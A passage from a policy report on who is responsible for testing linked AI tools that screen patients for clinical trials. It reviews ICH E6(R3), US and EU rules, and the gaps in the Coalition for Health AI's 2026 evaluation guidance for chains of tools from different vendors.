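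The hospital is the natural choice to test that connection, because it chose both tools and can see the patient's whole record. But it may not know how the matcher uses the stage, and a small hospital may have nobody who can run the test. Wójcik and colleagues think small sites will need evidence and support from the trial's sponsor or the vendor. They also point out that most trial agreements don't include money for local validation or monitoring, so the work may never happen. A hospital could at least require vendors to announce updates in advance, provide a test version and record which value each output used. It would be fair to hold a vendor responsible for faults that only the vendor can fix, such as a matcher discarding the date of a stage.

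Within a trial, the sponsor and investigator remain accountable under ICH E6(R3), the current Good Clinical Practice guideline, and can't transfer that accountability to a vendor by contract. Under the guideline, sites should also validate computer systems in proportion to their risk and keep audit trails. In the United States, 21 CFR Part 11 covers electronic records and signatures. These rules give sites a strong reason to avoid enrolling ineligible patients, since an inspector can find that mistake in the trial's records, whereas wrongly excluding a patient usually leaves no such evidence.

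Other rules add little for linked tools. The FDA's exemption for decision support sets no limit on errors in a tool's inputs. Wójcik and colleagues interpret the EU's AI Act to cover a commercial language model that prescreens patients, but usually not to class it as high-risk. The main duties are then to train staff and to tell people when they are dealing with AI. European data protection law restricts some decisions made without human involvement, which could matter when a matcher rejects patients without anyone reviewing them. Nobody has yet tested in court whether missing a clinical trial is serious enough for the restriction to apply.

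In August 2026, the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group of health systems, developers and researchers, released voluntary guidance on matching patients to clinical trials. Its *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* recommends measuring sensitivity, specificity and calibration, differences between patient groups, the quality of explanations, review time and enrolment, and counting how many patients remain after each stage of screening. That count could reveal an unusual drop after an extraction step, but not whether the patients removed were really ineligible. The framework has no measure of errors that a matcher inherits from another tool, or of whether corrections reach the tools that need them. In its announcement, CHAI (2026) said the difficult questions its working group kept returning to included how to handle missing or stale data and what uncertainty should accompany each match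 or exclusion.

CHAI doesn't say who should test a chain of tools from different vendors. Its *Use Case* document addresses developers and "implementers", whom it defines as those responsible for buying, deploying or realising a system as a whole. That definition fits a hospital, although one that buys two tools separately may not think of them as one system.

CHAI's separate *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* for AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, comes closer to what linked tools need. It includes measures of whether each intermediate step is correct, how performance changes with faulty inputs, whether every step has a test to repeat after updates, and whether staff can trace a task from start to finish. It gives no pass mark for most of these because the research it cites doesn't support one. CHAI's *Agentic AI* page excludes static predictive models and one-off summaries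 made without other tools. The framework might therefore not cover a hospital's extraction tool and matcher if they share only a field in the health record.
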